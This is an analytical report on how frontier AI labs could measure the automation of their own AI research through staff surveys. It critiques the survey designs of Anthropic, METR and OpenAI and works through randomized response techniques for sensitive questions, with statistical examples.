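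If a model crosses the threshold, it counts as "highly capable", and an outside reviewer must examine a fuller version of any heavily redacted risk report Anthropic publishes on it. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead over its competitors, it commits to delaying development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Employees therefore have a reason to give a low figure if they want to avoid a delay, or a high one if they want a delay.

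Anthropic's position changed quickly this autumn. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

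A decision based on expectations leaves room for judgement, which staff reports can influence. These reports are already part of the public argument. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra calculates that doubling the rate of progress might by now require researchers to work about ten times faster, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff informally report. If those staff exaggerate, the agreement between the two numbers means less.

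Regulation creates similar incentives. Under IFP's proposal for thresholds on automated AI R&D, a high figure could bring restrictions. Legislators might take a low figure as evidence that no rule is needed. Employees would prefer one or the other depending on whether they want the rule.

The effect of share value is less clear. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public while urging the industry to pause AI development. Investors might read heavy automation as a sign that a lab is ahead of its rivals or that governments will intervene, so staff who own shares could want the figure to be higher or lower.

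Some staff care more about AI risk than about the share price. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, resigned from Anthropic over AI risk in September, and that the company's alignment science lead agreed with him the next day. A worried employee who stays might overstate automation to make a slowdown more likely. Or they might take particular care to be accurate, because safety decisions depend on the answer.

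These incentives don't show that anyone has lied, and we can't infer behaviour directly from them. In November, for example, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold that brings it extra obligations.

The effect on a total depends on how many people distort their answers and by how much. If 50 of a lab's 500 researchers each overstate AI's share of their work by 30 points, the average rises by 3 points. That would matter little for a general description of the lab, but it could put a lab that is close to a threshold over it. In a survey of 20 people, two respondents who overstate by the same amount would have the same effect.

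### Pressure from the questionnaire

The wording of a question and its answer options can distort answers even from people who know the truth and have no reason to hide it. "How many times faster are you with AI?" implies that AI makes people faster. If the options start at 1, nobody can report a slowdown like the one in the 2025 trial. Someone who would choose 1.5 on a scale that ends at 3 may choose 3 on a scale that ends at 20, because 3 looks modest on the longer scale.

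Respondents may also answer an easier question than the one asked. For example, they may report how much faster they work when the survey asks how much more value they produce. In long questionnaires, tired respondents tend to repeat their previous answer or pick a round number.

METR (2026) named framing, sample size and question granularity among its reasons for giving little weight to Anthropic's survey in an earlier risk report. What respondents already know can also affect their answers. In METR's own survey, its staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. That knowledge might have corrected their misperception or pushed their answers too low.

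Because the four errors have different causes, each calls for a different test.

| Error | Likely direction | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misperception | Too high in METR's 2025 trial; too low when people don't see what AI did | Compare answers with timed tasks, randomly assigned with or without AI, or with records of the same work |
| Self-protective misreporting | Too low where AI use looks like weakness; too high where employers reward it | Ask one random group directly and another by a method that hides each person's answer |
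| Outcome-motivated misreporting | Towards the total that the respondent wants | Compare answers with records that respondents can't alter, and see whether people with different stakes describe the same work differently |
| Questionnaire pressure | Either way, depending on the wording and the scale | Give random groups different wordings, answer scales and question orders |

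## Asking staff directly

The simplest survey design is to ask researchers what AI does for them and accept their answers. METR wants labs to run such surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that no other method can. But a direct questionnaire does not by itself correct the four errors. Its accuracy depends on the wording, who answers, and whether they feel free to be honest.

### Anthropic's 16-person survey

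In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI R&D. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools). Anthropic reported that none of the employees believed the model met the threshold.

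Anthropic showed METR the questions privately. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which Anthropic received in April, first objects to the answer scale. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 1% or 45%. The answers therefore couldn't support Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

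The survey's framing also hinted at the expected answer. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. The opening line told employees that their answers were a main input on ruling that level in or out, and the table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doesn't think it was wrong to mention the purpose and rates the framing as a minor issue, but finds it plausible that the wording led employees to give lower answers.

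Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It found no sign of strong pressure, but warns that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

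Following up on only one kind of answer can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose 3 of 16 employees really think the model has at least an even chance of reaching the threshold. One of them misreads the question and picks the lowest option, while 2 of the other 13 misread it and pick a higher one, so the first count is 4. If the lab questions only those 4, the two of them who misread the question correct themselves and the count falls to 2. Questioning all 16 would have given the correct count of 3.

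One of the five never directly put the chance below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR then updated its review, assuming that Anthropic will disclose the missing answer and describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey question did. METR kept its other criticisms.

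METR also doubts that the employees could have known the answer. They had to judge how much better the model might perform with improvements nobody had made yet, and some may have used it only briefly. METR therefore wants Anthropic to state what access respondents had and for how long. Replacing an entry-level researcher may also be the wrong threshold. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, progress could speed up greatly before AI could replace any researcher.

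METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and several months of public use without credible reports of automated research.

### Anthropic's two productivity surveys

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and held 53 in-depth interviews. Staff reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive. The full questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, shows how Anthropic arrived at these figures.

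The productivity question had eight options: one for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done, in steps of 20 percentage points up to ">100% more". Someone who produced slightly more than twice as much therefore ticked the same box as someone who produced ten times as much. Suppose five people get 50% more done and five get 300% more. The true average gain is 175%, but an analyst who counts the top box as 110% will calculate 80%. The fourfold figure from the 2026 poll is a gain of 300%, which a lab that kept the 2025 scale could not have measured.

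Anthropic also asked people to rate, on the same scale, how productive they had been 12 months earlier. Few people can remember that, and some presumably start from how they work now and subtract the progress they believe AI has made. The questions about current use didn't specify a period, so one person might have described the previous day and another the previous quarter.

The most useful part of the questionnaire is a list of 11 tasks, such as debugging, writing tests and high-level planning. For each task, staff rated how Claude changed the time they spent and, separately, how much they produced, on a balanced scale from a significant decrease to a significant increase. They could also explain why Claude had made a task slower. But almost all the tasks are software engineering, and there is no separate item for help with choosing an experiment or watching a training run. Researchers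 could mention such help under an open question about other tasks, but there they could report only how often they used Claude, not how it affected their time or output. A note above the columns also described less time spent as "more productive", which isn't true if the result is worse.

Much less is public about the 2026 poll of 130 people. METR describes it as a poll on Slack, a workplace chat program. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic didn't publish the question or how long people spent on it. It is also unclear how much Anthropic believes the fourfold figure, although it said it took the result seriously and that the result matched internal experience.

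Redwood doubts the figure because of what it would imply if it meant a serial labor acceleration of four. Redwood models the speed of AI R&D as

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how many times faster staff work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research runs about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and one third to larger training runs, so progress as a whole would run at ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times its previous speed.

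That would have been close to the doubling in Anthropic's safety policy. Yet Anthropic said the doubling would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what it had observed. In Redwood's formula, a 40-fold acceleration of staff would speed up progress more than fivefold. Either Anthropic has a model of progress in which extra labour counts for very little, or the "four" in the poll means something much weaker than staff working at four times their normal speed. It could, for example, be how many times longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, including tasks that nobody would have done by hand.

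This argument is about consistency, and it depends on guesses. Redwood also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. Redwood's estimate of the gain, about 1.55, rests partly on an impression of what well-informed Anthropic employees think.

Later evidence makes large gains harder to dismiss. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found in its autumn assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this. If it explained all of it, and if benchmark gains were a fair measure of progress, Redwood's formula would put staff acceleration at nearly 5, with a range of about 3 to 11. But METR's assessment came half a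 year after the poll, when staff had newer models, so we can't use it to determine whether the respondents were right in March or which question they thought they were answering.

### Comparing answers with one another

METR tried to reduce that ambiguity in its survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. It asked about value as well as speed. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of that value they could have produced without AI.

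METR can use these questions to check whether people's answers are consistent. Someone who says last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that, without AI, they would have produced about half the value in that month. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. It also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because the copies would have to coordinate, but the answers showed no clear difference. Respondents disagreed about which of the three versions was the most intuitive.

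METR gave each response penalty points for contradictions and other anomalies, then removed the responses with the most points, which came from 10 of 359 people (3%). About a third of respondents had no anomalies. Most of METR's central findings did not depend on how strict the filter was, but the median for speed sometimes did.

These checks can catch careless answers but not sincere mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that AI triples the value of their work can give consistent answers of three months, three copies and one third, and pass every check. METR makes the same point and adds that people may have guessed that it would compare their answers.

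Looking at people's work was a more revealing test. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew about agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two. None of the seven cases clearly supported a tenfold gain in value, but they were chosen because they were extreme, so they can't show how accurate ordinary answers are.

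METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. METR weakly favors the explanation that knowing about the 2025 trial made their estimates more accurate, but it also suggests that they may do different work or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. Choosing between these explanations would require an independent measure of how much AI helped them.

The sample is another problem. METR recruited people through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Even if every reply reported a gain, the share of everyone emailed who had gained could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have thought a lot about AI are probably more willing to finish a long survey about it. METR says many respondents complained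 of fatigue.

### Asking what people would give up

Another approach is to ask people what they would give up to keep AI. OpenAI surveyed 101 people for its November report. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent to a hypothetical question thought having frontier agents for three months would be worth losing 40% of the team.

We can convert this into an uplift. If a team of ten would give up at most four people to keep its agents, then six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without them. The uplift is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, which is closer to what METR's question about copies measures than to a speedup. The calculation assumes that the colleagues leave for the same three months, and that the alternative is no agents at all rather than slightly older ones. Respondents may also have been reluctant to offer up their colleagues' jobs, in which case 1.67 is too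 low.

METR's median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, because it had an AI model estimate the salaries and because employers receive much of the benefit of faster work. Some people offered more than their whole salary. METR proposes asking employers instead, and taking AI away from some respondents for a month so that the choice is real. Frontier labs would resist this as much as they would a controlled trial.

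OpenAI's interviews provided evidence about where ideas came from, which the headcount question could not. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that AI's role changed in the deciding and designing phases of research, which usage records capture least well. However, the interviews covered only a sample of ideas, and researchers may give AI too much or too little credit.

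### Asking about particular tasks

When people are asked about "your productivity", they average over everything they do. When researchers ask about activities separately, the answers differ a lot. Another OpenAI study from November surveyed 251 scientists outside the company using its models under a programme for academics. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that they estimated research coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long. About 45% said that having to check or correct answers limited AI's value. All had chosen to join the programme, and 98% expected AI to speed up discovery. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates, because people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

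The best published template for these questions is Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). In July, Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed adults in the US about ten common tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. For each task, it asked whether they used AI, how much of the task AI performed, whether the task now took more or less time, and how heavily they edited the output. It also asked whether AI had taken over work that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

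The answers suggest that using AI for a task is very different from handing the task over to it. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for it, but only 10% said that AI did all or nearly all of the work. A survey that asked only about use would have produced only the first figure. People reported saving time in 37% of cases where AI assisted with part of a task, and in 53% of cases where it did most or all of the task. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Anthropic's 2025 productivity question would have been poorly suited to measuring this, because it had one option for getting less done and six for getting more done.

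Some of Epoch AI's questions also ask less of people's imagination. Employees can usually say whether an agent wrote most of last week's analysis code, but they have to guess how long the analysis would have taken by hand. A lab could use Epoch AI's finer list of AI R&D tasks and ask each researcher three things about every task they worked on last week:

- How many hours did you spend on it, including time spent instructing and checking AI?
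- Which of these six descriptions, from AL0 to AL5, fits most of that work?
- Did you or a colleague do this work by hand a year ago?

The first question supplies the weights for the fixed basket, if the lab uses the hours from one early round for every later round. The second supplies the automation levels. The third separates work that AI took over from work that nobody did before.

OpenAI already collects something similar to the first answer. Part of its November report covers how researchers allocate their time, which OpenAI lists among the inputs to research. People also make mistakes when reporting hours, and impossible allocations of working time were the most common anomaly in METR's survey. A form that requires the hours to add up to the length of the week would prevent impossible answers, but people could still enter the wrong hours.

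### Which improvements have evidence behind them

None of these surveys checked respondents' answers against known correct ones, so most advice on how to word the questions is based on reasoning. Some of the suggested wording changes have at least been used in practice.

| Change | Who has used or proposed it | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about particular tasks | Used by Epoch AI and Anthropic | Gives more detailed answers; nobody has checked their accuracy |
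| Value as well as speed | Used by METR | Gives lower figures for value; nobody knows how close they are to the truth |
| A recall period of a month or less | METR asked about last month; Anthropic asked about a year ago | None from these surveys |
| Neutral title and wording | Proposed by METR | None from these surveys |
| Finer answer scale | Proposed by METR | Follows from arithmetic, since one wide option hides large differences |
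| Random sampling | Used by Epoch AI for US workers | Reduces self-selection; none of the lab surveys reports using it |
| Asking managers | Proposed by METR | None |
| A survey run by outsiders | Proposed by Redwood Research | None for lab staff |

A lab could test the effect of wording by randomly splitting its staff in half and giving each half a different version of the same questionnaire. The standard error of the difference between their answers is √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the halves and p is the share who answer yes. If p is about 30% and each half has 250 people, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the lab would probably notice if a loaded title moved answers by 10 points. If Anthropic's 16 respondents were split into two groups of eight, it would be 23 points, and only a very large effect would be noticeable. The test can show whether a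 title changes the answers but not which version is closer to the truth, although there is little reason to prefer a title that gives away the expected answer.

With a short recall period, the week a survey covers may be unusual. During the launch of a large training run, for example, a team may do little except watch it. The lab can ask a different random group each week and average the results over a quarter, so that each person answers only occasionally. However, a short period doesn't help people imagine working without AI. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had done the jobs themselves and still got the comparison wrong.

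Research groups disagree about whom to ask. Epoch AI drew its respondents from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses, so that enthusiasts couldn't volunteer. Redwood would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about them than from an unbiased sample. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, reasoning that they are closer to being experts and might give more grounded answers.

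Whom to ask depends on the question. A random sample, or the whole staff, is better for finding out what happened last week, since no expert knows what 500 researchers did. For "How much less would this team achieve without AI?", a manager who has watched several people work with and without agents may have a better basis for comparison than any one of those people. But managers see results more clearly than how people got them, and some have promised their superiors that AI will be worthwhile. METR's survey included 48 founders and managers, but they were not rating other respondents' work. A lab could ask managers and their teams about the same month and see how far they disagree, though that would not show who was right.

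The obvious remedy for self-protective misreporting is to keep respondents anonymous from their employer, which Anthropic's 2025 survey didn't do. The survey form began with the respondent's name, followed by questions about their team, role, years of experience, number of direct reports and start date. Even without the name, two of those answers could identify almost anyone on a team of eight. Anthropic must also have known who gave which answer in the Opus 4.6 survey, because it messaged the five people who gave unwelcome answers.

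Collecting names lets a surveyor clear up misunderstandings and compare answers with records. Redwood would like a third party to run such surveys, mainly so that results from different companies are comparable. A third party could also keep the names and give the lab only totals, though staff would have to trust it. Totals for small groups can still reveal individual answers. For example, if a lab learns that all four members of a team admitted to merging code that no human had read, it knows what each of them said.

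## Randomized response

A third party that runs a survey still knows what each researcher reported. With randomized response, each respondent uses a chance device to add noise before answering, so a single answer doesn't show what that researcher did. An analyst who knows how much noise the device adds on average can subtract it from the total.

### Warner's spinner

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed giving each respondent a spinner that points to A with a known probability p and to B the rest of the time. A lab could use this to estimate how many of its researchers relied on AI to lead a main task, with A standing for "AI led one of my main tasks last week" and B for "AI led none of my main tasks last week". Each researcher spins in private and, without revealing where the spinner pointed, says "yes" if it pointed to the statement that is true of them and "no" otherwise.

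Let π be the true share of researchers for whom A is true. A "yes" can come from one of them whose spinner pointed to A, which has probability πp, or from one of the others whose spinner pointed to B, which has probability (1 − π)(1 − p). If λ is the share who say "yes", then on average

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + π(2p − 1)

Subtracting 1 − p and dividing by 2p − 1 gives the estimate:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

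If p is 0.7 and 42% of researchers say "yes", the estimate is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4, or 30%.

The observed λ varies by chance between samples of n people, with variance λ(1 − λ)/n. Because the estimate divides λ by 2p − 1, its variance is

λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

If p is 1, this is an ordinary direct question. If p is 0.5, everyone is equally likely to say "yes", so the answers contain no information. Between 0.5 and 1, a lower p gives more privacy but less precision. Warner calculates that when half the population belongs to group A and p is 0.75, it takes about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest answers to a direct question. He leaves it to later studies to find out whether people would be more honest with a spinner.

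### Other ways to add the noise

In the forced-response version, each researcher might roll a die in private. Anyone who rolls a one says "yes", anyone who rolls a six says "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. If λ is the observed share of "yes" answers, f₁ the probability of a forced "yes" and f₀ the probability of a forced "no", the estimated share whose true answer is "yes" is (λ − f₁)/(1 − f₁ − f₀). In another version, the roll determines whether each researcher answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday is in the first half of the year.

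The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, needs no device. Each researcher reads two statements:

- AI led one of my main tasks last week.
- My mother's birthday is in October, November or December.

They then choose between "both or neither is true" and "exactly one is true". The birthday replaces the spinner, with p at about 0.25, and Warner's formula still works with λ as the share who choose "both or neither". Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, give an example in which 65% choose "both or neither", so the estimate is (0.65 + 0.25 − 1)/(−0.5), or 20%. One advantage they see is that neither option is obviously safe, so a nervous respondent gains nothing by lying. The protection depends on the birthday staying private, though, and a close colleague might know it.

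Respondents can scramble a numerical answer, such as hours or a percentage. Suppose each researcher draws a whole number from 0 to 40 at random and adds it to the hours they spent supervising agents last week. Someone who spent 12 hours and drew 17 reports 29. The random numbers average 20, so the analyst subtracts 20 from the average report. If true hours have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 10, the standard error for 400 people rises from 0.5 hours to about 0.8, a modest loss of precision. But extreme reports still reveal something about individuals, since a researcher who reports 75 must have spent at least 35 hours.

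Warner suggested another approach for quantities: divide them into classes and ask a separate randomized question about each. A lab could do this with automation levels, but it would have to ask every researcher six questions per task.

### What the noise costs

Suppose 400 researchers answer, and AI led a main task for 30% of them. The table compares four designs, assuming everyone is honest and follows the instructions. Its last column gives the probability that AI led a main task for someone who gives the more revealing of the two answers.

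| Design | Standard error | Probability behind the more revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.3 points | 100% |
| Forced response with a die | 3.6 points | 68% |
| Crosswise, p = 0.25 | 4.9 points | 56% |
| Warner, p = 0.7 | 6.2 points | 50% |

For Warner's design, λ is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58/400)/0.4 = 0.062. For the crosswise model, λ is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.60, and the standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40/400)/0.5 = 0.049. The crosswise model is more precise here only because of the value of p. With p at 0.75, Warner's spinner would have the same standard error and protect people equally well.

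This loss of precision is worthwhile only if enough people would lie when asked directly. If the true rate is 30% and a fifth of the researchers with something to admit deny it, direct questioning gives an estimate of 24%, a bias of 6 points. Combined with the standard error, this bias produces a typical error of 6.4 points, slightly larger than that of Warner's design. The crosswise model becomes more accurate than direct questioning when more than about one in seven of these researchers would deny it.

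Surveying everyone doesn't remove the noise either. Warner splits the variance into a part due to sampling and a part due to the device, which works out as

π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

If the 400 researchers are the lab's entire research staff, there is no sampling error, and a direct question, answered honestly, would give the exact share. Warner's design would still have a standard error of 5.7 points, because the spinners would land differently each time the lab ran the survey.

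### Tests against known answers

These calculations assume that the noise makes people honest and that they apply it correctly. A 2005 meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues covered 35 years of research. According to *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018), it found that randomized response gave more valid results than direct questions on average, but that results varied a lot. Only six of the published studies had checked individual people's answers on sensitive topics, such as arrests or welfare fraud, against the truth.

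Randomized response did less well in later tests. *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Wolter and Preisendörfer, 2013) used data from 552 face-to-face interviews with people whom a court had convicted of minor offences, so the honest answer about a conviction was always "yes". *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) lists this study among those where randomized response worked less well than expected. Because everyone in the sample had a conviction, the study could measure how many people deny a conviction, but not whether people without one would wrongly admit to one.

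The most favourable result comes from Mississippi's November 2011 referendum on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found only 44% of likely voters against it, but 57.6% voted against, which suggests that many people had hidden their view. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro telephoned 2,655 people who had voted, according to official records. They chose 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong, with 65.3% voting "no".

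They tested four methods. When asked directly, only about 30% of respondents said they had voted "no". In the list experiment, one random group counted how many of four political activities they had done, such as paying union dues. Another group's list also included voting for the amendment. The averages were 1.544 and 2.106, so an estimated 56% had voted for it and 44% had not. In the endorsement experiment, people rated the state's governor, and one random group first heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. A statistical model estimated opposition to the amendment from the difference in ratings between the groups.

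For randomized response, people tossed a coin twice. The first toss was for a practice question about whether they had voted at all. After the second toss, they said "yes" if the coin landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". Half would have said it because of the coin, so the estimated share who voted for the amendment is (0.685 − 0.5)/0.5 = 37%. That leaves 63% against, which is close to the true figure.

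| Method | Did not answer | Average error in the "no" share across counties |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 19% | 24 points too low |
| List experiment | About 2% | 15 points too low |
| Endorsement experiment | Under 1% | 7 points too high |
| Randomized response | 13% | 4 points too high |

The endorsement experiment's standard errors were about twice those of randomized response at equal sample sizes. A statistical test suggested that the extra item in the list experiment changed how people answered the other four, which may be why the list experiment did poorly.

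The randomized response result also calls for caution. About 8% of respondents said "no" to the practice question, although all of them had voted. When interviewers asked how the first toss had landed, 65% of those who replied said heads, compared with the 50% expected from a fair coin. If the surplus came from people who said "heads" without tossing a coin, the estimate falls from 63% to 55%, which is still much better than the estimate from the direct question.

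The design also protected people who had voted for the amendment, rather than those with the embarrassing answer. A "no" could come only from someone who had tossed tails and had not voted for the amendment, so it revealed that answer. Privacy may therefore not explain why the method worked. Some people might have said "no" out of habit or confusion, which would have pushed the estimate in the right direction. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked for this and found that counties with more wrong answers to the practice question did not have higher estimates of opposition.

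### Innocent people who won't say "yes"

A lab could avoid that flaw by making the forced answer the embarrassing one. If the question is "Did you merge any code last month that no human had read?", a researcher who rolls a one has to say "yes" even if she read every line. She may refuse because "yes" looks like a confession.

*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found evidence of this fear in nine experiments. In several of them, randomized response gave lower estimates than direct questions, and in some the estimates were below zero. The effect disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way. A small change to the method, meant to reassure people that nobody would misread their answers, reduced the problem.

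A few refusals can produce an impossible result. Suppose 2% of researchers merged unread code and everyone rolls a die as before. The share of "yes" answers should be 1/6 + (4/6) × 0.02, or 18%. If half of those who roll a one say "no" instead, the share falls to 9.7%, and the estimate is (0.097 − 0.167)/0.667, or about minus 10%. A negative estimate at least shows that something went wrong. If the true share were 30%, the same refusals would lower the estimate to 17.5%, which looks plausible.

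### False admissions

The crosswise model avoids forced answers, and in many studies it has produced more admissions than direct questions. Its answers may also be harder to fake. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 students about a sensitive traffic behaviour and instructed some of them to make themselves look good. The instruction badly distorted answers to the direct question but had no effect on the crosswise estimates.

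However, a method that produces more admissions may be producing false ones. Höglinger and Jann tested for this with 6,152 online workers who could win $2 in a dice game. In one version, players silently predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. Since only one in six predictions should succeed, the researchers could calculate that about 25% of players had cheated. In the other version, players won by rolling a six, and the software recorded the roll, so the researchers knew exactly who had cheated (about 5%). They then randomly assigned players to be asked about cheating either directly or with the forced-response, unrelated-question or crosswise method.

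In the prediction game, only 10% of cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and the forced-response and unrelated-question versions did not significantly improve on this. The crosswise model detected 28% of cheaters, but it also classified 10.7% of honest players as cheaters. Its overall estimate of about 15% was the closest of the four to the true rate of about 25%, but more than half of that estimate came from honest players (0.75 × 10.7% is 8 points, against 0.25 × 28%, or 7 points, from cheaters). In the game with recorded rolls, the crosswise estimate was about 8 points too high, while the direct question was accurate.

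None of the three indirect methods classified people better overall than the direct question. In the recorded game, they also seemed to detect a smaller share of the cheaters, although the differences were at most marginally significant. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some players, knowing that the researchers could check, would have confessed if asked directly but used the noise to hide a lie. Lab staff who know that their employer has logs may be in a similar position.

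Höglinger and Diekmann found the same problem without needing to know who was lying. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Hardly anyone in the panel could truthfully say yes. Direct questions put both rates at practically zero, but the crosswise model put them at 8% for the organ and 5% for the disease. They also checked answers about school qualifications, where the crosswise total was about right only because false admissions and false denials nearly cancelled out.

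### The arithmetic of careless answers

One likely cause of these false admissions is that some people don't follow the instructions and choose an option at random. Half of them will choose "both or neither", and with λ at 0.5 the formula gives 50%, whatever p is. If a share r of respondents answers this way, the survey will on average find

(1 − r)π + 0.5r

If 10% of respondents answer at random, a true rate of 2% appears as 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. A true rate of 30% appears as 32%, which hardly matters. A true rate of 80% appears as 77%, so common behaviour looks less common than it is.

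Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that 12% to 30% of respondents to crosswise surveys are inattentive, which is more than the 10% assumed here. At those rates, a true 2% would be measured as between 8% and 16%. They also examined 49 published crosswise estimates from 21 studies. Many would remain significantly different from the direct-question estimates only if fewer than 20% of respondents had been inattentive.

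Random answering may not be the whole explanation. Höglinger and Diekmann found that unsuitable birthday questions, the lack of a "don't know" option and people rushing through the instructions each accounted for only some of the false admissions. In a 2022 experiment, Meisters and colleagues compared rare with common behaviour and shameful with admirable behaviour, and found that random answering made only a minor difference.

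### Remedies

Surveyors can explain the method, give people a practice question, and drop those who get it wrong, but these steps may not eliminate false admissions. Höglinger and Diekmann included an introduction and a practice question, and Höglinger and Jann removed people who failed an attention test, yet both studies still found false admissions. Dropping people can also introduce a new bias if those who fail the check behave differently from the rest. At a lab, for example, the people who use agents most might be the ones who skim the instructions, so dropping them would bias the estimate of AI use downward.

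Cheating-detection models estimate how many people ignore the instructions and favor a particular answer. In the extended crosswise model, half the sample gets a harmless statement that is true with probability p, and the other half gets one that is true with probability 1 − p. If everyone follows the instructions, the shares choosing "exactly one" in the two halves add up to 100%. If the shares are 43% and 65%, which add up to 108%, an estimated 8% of people choose "exactly one" regardless of the truth, perhaps because it seems safer. The model can't detect random answering, because random answers split evenly between the two options and leave the total at 100%.

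For that, Atsusaka and Stevenson add an anchor question, a second crosswise question about something sensitive that nobody has done. Their example is paying a bribe to get to the top of a waiting list for an organ transplant. A lab could ask about running an unsupervised agent on a computing cluster that was shut all week. If the harmless statement is true for 25% of people, then 75% of attentive respondents should choose "both or neither". If only 72.5% do, the estimated attentive share is a = (0.725 − 0.5)/(0.75 − 0.5) = 90%. The corrected estimate is

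(π̂ − 0.5(1 − a)) / a

where π̂ is the uncorrected one. The 6.8% then becomes (0.068 − 0.05)/0.9, or 2%.

This correction worked in Atsusaka and Stevenson's simulations, even when people with something to hide were less attentive than others. It requires people to be equally attentive to both questions, and those who answer at random to choose each option half the time. A surveyor can ensure the second condition by shuffling the order of the options. The correction also requires a large sample, because the estimate of the attentive share is noisy. With 400 respondents, the correction in this example removes a bias of 4.8 points but raises the standard error from 4.5 points to about 7, so the typical error hardly changes. With 2,000 respondents, the correction reduces the typical error from about 5 points to 3.

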